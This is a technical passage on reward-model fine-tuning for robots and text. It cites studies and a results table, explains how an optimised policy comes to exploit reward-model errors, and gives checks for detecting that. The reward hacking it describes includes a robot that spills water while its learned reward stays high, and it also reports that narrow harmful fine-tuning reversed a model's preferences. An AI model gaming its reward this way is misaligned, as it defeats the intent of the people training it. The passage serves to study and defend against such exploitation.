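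Freezing part of the network also has mixed results. In *GRAM* (2025), it raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights by 2.6 points on a standard reward-model benchmark, but a model with 3 billion weights had no similar gain. Freezing could also lower accuracy on data like the training set.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of restricting fine-tuning. A reward model with 1 billion weights labelled comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset, and a model with 8 billion weights learned from those labels. The table shows how many percentage points the larger model gained over the smaller one on HelpSteer3 and on two datasets not used in its training.

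| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| LoRA with half the added weights | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Averaging with the original weights | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Penalty on changes to the hidden states | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restriction improved transfer to both unfamiliar datasets. Le and colleagues' method, in the last row, penalises the squared distance between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original, which adds about 14% to training time. The weakest of the three penalties they tried worked best, so the encoder needs some freedom to change.

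The method does not always help, since with a different family of models it did 2.6 points worse than the labelling model on Anthropic Helpful. The tests also don't include a frozen encoder or full fine-tuning, and the labels came from a model rather than from people.

Fine-tuning can also fail by changing the model too little. *Residual Reward Models* pretrained a robot reward model to match rewards on demonstrations and then switched to preference labels. The gradient fell almost to zero at the switch, and the reward model stopped learning.

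Fine-tuning on narrow data carries a more serious risk. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a strong reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain, and the model's preferences reversed in seven other domains. Part of the cause was that narrow fine-tuning moved the hidden states of good and harmful responses closer together, which happened even with harmless data. Further training can therefore cause this kind of compression.

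With a few hundred labels, it makes sense to start with a frozen encoder and check what information it lacks. If the encoder needs to change, training the head first adds little computation, and the evidence is stronger for an auxiliary loss than for unrestricted fine-tuning. No experiment here compares all the options on the same robot images, so this order of preference is based mostly on results from photographs and text.

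### What optimisation adds

A reward model's errors matter more once a policy trains on its scores. Suppose the embeddings leave something out in 1% of situations, and the reward model therefore wrongly scores those situations 2 points above everything else. A policy that reweights its original behaviour by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ raises their share to 7% at a temperature $\beta$ of 1, 36% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.25, while the reward model's accuracy on the old data stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between the reward model's accuracy on the training data and on the optimised policy's behaviour the reward-model generalization gap.

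Dong and colleagues show that this kind of reweighting changes the squared embedding error $e$ by the covariance between each pair's squared error and the weight that the update gives the pair. The error therefore grows when pairs with large errors tend to have high rewards. In their synthetic test, it grew over ten rounds. They also prove that the process can only settle where the reward is the same for every response that still occurs, so nothing in the process favours a good embedding.

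Reweighting by the learned reward does not change the balance between observations that share an embedding, because they also share a learned reward. A real policy can change that balance for other reasons. For example, if the robot walks faster, it reaches the table sooner but spills more water. The learned reward is 0.68 per step on either floor, so spilling does not lower it. In the worst case, every step follows a spill, and the learned reward is still 0.68 while the true reward is −0.4.

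Preserving the encoder's features seems to reduce exploitation of the reward model. In one of the GRM experiments, the reward model selected the best of up to 405 responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model trained on much more data served as the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the responses selected by GRM scored 1.5, and those selected by an ordinary reward model scored 0.5. When a policy was trained on the ordinary reward models, its score from the judge began to fall early while the learned reward kept rising, whereas both rose with GRM. The judge was itself trained on Unified-Feedback, so people might rate the responses differently.

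A held-out test set can miss a rare error. A problem that appears in none of 300 random comparisons could still affect 1% of situations, which was enough in the example above. The spinning arm and the do-nothing policy are earlier cases in which a reward model fitted its labels but still gave high scores to bad behaviour.

### Checks on an embedding and its reward

**Probing for facts that should affect the reward.** A linear probe can test whether the frozen embeddings linearly encode facts the judges care about, such as whether the floor is wet or the gripper holds the cup. The probe is trained on a few hundred observations labeled with these facts, then tested on new episodes. Accuracy has to be measured separately for wet and dry floors, because if nine in ten floors are dry, a probe that always predicts "dry" is right 90% of the time.

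When the linear probe fails, a small nonlinear one shows whether the fact is present in a more complicated form. If that fails too, but a network trained on the raw images succeeds, the encoder has probably lost the fact. A successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the reward head uses it.

**Compare inputs that differ in one fact.** In a simulator, a researcher can render the same scene with and without the spill. On a real robot, two photographs from a fixed camera will do. The useful yardstick is how far the embedding moves when something irrelevant changes, such as the lighting:

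- If the spill moves the embedding no further than the lighting does, a new head is unlikely to help, and the encoder needs to change.
- If the embedding moves but the reward doesn't, labels that compare wet and dry floors can teach the head the difference.
- If the reward moves the wrong way, the labels probably link spills to something good, such as speed.

The lighting change is itself also a test, because it should not change the reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) runs the equivalent test on text and finds edits that keep a response's meaning but reverse the reward model's preference.

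People should label new segments of the trained policy's behaviour, including random segments and those with the highest predicted reward, where exploitation is most likely to show. They should compare these segments with each other and with segments from the earlier policy, without seeing the scores. With 100 comparisons, the measured accuracy is uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way, which is enough to notice a fall from 90% to 60%. They need to repeat the check after each round of training, because a policy that can no longer exploit one error may exploit another.

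Fresh labels can also help locate the fault if several people judge the same pairs and the head is then trained on their answers. If the people disagree, no embedding will resolve the disagreement. If they agree and the head learns their answers, the old labels didn't cover the new behaviour. If they agree but the loss stays near 0.69, the embedding probably lacks the information their judgments depend on.
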